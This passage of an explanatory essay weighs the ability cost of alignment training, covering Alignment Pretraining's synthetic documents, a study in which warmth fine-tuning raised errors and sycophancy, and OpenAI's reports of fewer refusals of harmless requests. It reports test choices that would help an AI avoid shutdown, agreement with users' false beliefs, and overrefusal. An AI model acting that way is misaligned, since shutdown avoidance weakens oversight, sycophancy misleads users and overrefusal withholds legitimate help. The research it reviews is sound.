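Developers can also try to improve a model's conduct before post-training begins. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this on a model with 6.9 billion parameters by adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text. The model was then given scenarios and asked to choose between two actions. A bad choice might, for example, help an AI avoid being shut down. The added documents lowered the rate of bad choices from 45 to 9 percent. On questions about topics the documents hadn't covered, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent.

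Much of the benefit survived ordinary post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model that had been trained on the documents chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for a model without them. The table gives the post-trained models' scores on seven ability tests, as percentages. The researchers added the documents throughout training, only during the last tenth of it, or in a short extra stage at the end.

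| Test | No added documents | Throughout | Last tenth | Extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| ARC Easy (science questions) | 85 | 74 | 83 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 37 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | 55 | 58 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
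| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 | 47 |

The average loss was 2 to 4 points, but some benchmarks fell substantially more. MMLU fell by 6 points in two of the three versions, and adding the documents throughout training also lowered ARC Easy and PIQA by 11 points each. The researchers call the tax minimal and write that MMLU and IFEval stayed largely the same, which is right only for IFEval.

It is less certain that the documents caused these losses. Pretraining is expensive, so the researchers trained each version only once and couldn't measure how much scores vary between identical runs. The version with documents throughout was also trained on its data in a different order. The version with an extra stage was trained on about a billion more tokens than the model it was compared with, half of them ordinary text. Comparing it with a control model trained on a billion more ordinary tokens would help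 show whether the documents or the additional training lowered its score. The researchers have released their models and data, so other groups can at least rerun the tests.

Adding the documents only in the short extra stage may preserve more ability, with slightly more bad choices. Without the special prompt, the post-trained model that had the documents throughout chose badly 13.2 percent of the time. The model that had them only in the extra stage did so 15.2 percent of the time, but kept about 2 more points of average ability. All of these models are far weaker than current commercial ones, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning, so the tax could be quite different for commercial models.

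### Training for a pleasant manner

Some training changes how a model expresses itself without being meant to change what it can do. Such training may lower the model's performance only slightly. For example, DeepSeek's reward for reasoning in a single language slightly reduced performance in coding but not in mathematics.

Training for warmth can reduce performance much more. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving the content. They then fine-tuned five post-trained models, from Llama with 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies and asked each model questions with known answers.

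Training for warmth raised the probability of an error by 7.43 percentage points across all the tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four tests. The effect was larger in emotional conversations. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

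Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls to find out whether warmth itself was responsible.

- **General ability:** scores on MMLU and on school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Safeguards:** the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.
- **Length:** the warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for this reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.
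- **A cold style:** the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be direct and neutral. The change in error rate ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13.
- **Prompting:** asking three of the original models to be warm also caused errors, though fewer and less consistently.

The cold-style control is the most persuasive, because it shows that fine-tuning on these conversations did not by itself cause the errors. It isn't perfect, since the two styles may differ in directness as well as warmth. The extra errors were wrong answers rather than refusals, because the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* excluded refusals from its analysis, except on the disinformation test, where it counted a refusal as correct.

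The models probably still had most of the knowledge they failed to use, given their stable MMLU scores. Some of the errors may come from a warm model avoiding contradicting the user, just as people soften unwelcome truths. But this can't explain all of them, because errors on plain trivia questions rose even when the user had offered no opinion.

Commercial models may show a smaller effect, because the experiment's rewriting instructions asked for "extremely warm" messages, as if from the user's closest friend, and because a developer could also reward accuracy during the same training. The experiment trained models only to imitate the rewritten replies, so it doesn't show that human feedback has this effect, though Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it might if raters reward warmth over correctness. Other researchers could repeat the experiment on the four open models.

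### Developers' reports of gains on both sides

OpenAI has reported making its models safer and more useful at the same time. In 2024 it introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a reasoning model to consider written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI found that this reduced both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests. In 2025, with GPT-5, it introduced safe completions, a method that rewards the most helpful answer within safety limits instead of training the model either to comply fully or to refuse. OpenAI again reported improvements in both safety and helpfulness.

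These results are plausible. A model that can work out why a request is harmful should be less likely to refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, and a reward for useful answers removes the incentive to refuse whenever in doubt. But fewer unnecessary refusals don't show that safety training left mathematics or coding ability intact. A new model's higher scores don't show this either, because other training could have made up for a loss.

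Anyone with access to a released model can measure how often it refuses harmless requests or gives harmful answers, but they can't remove its safety training to see how it would score without it. To show that, a developer would have to train a second version only to be helpful, keep everything else the same, and publish both sets of scores with refusals counted separately. Anthropic trained helpful-only models for its 2022 experiments, so this comparison is feasible, and a developer could publish the scores without releasing the less safe model.
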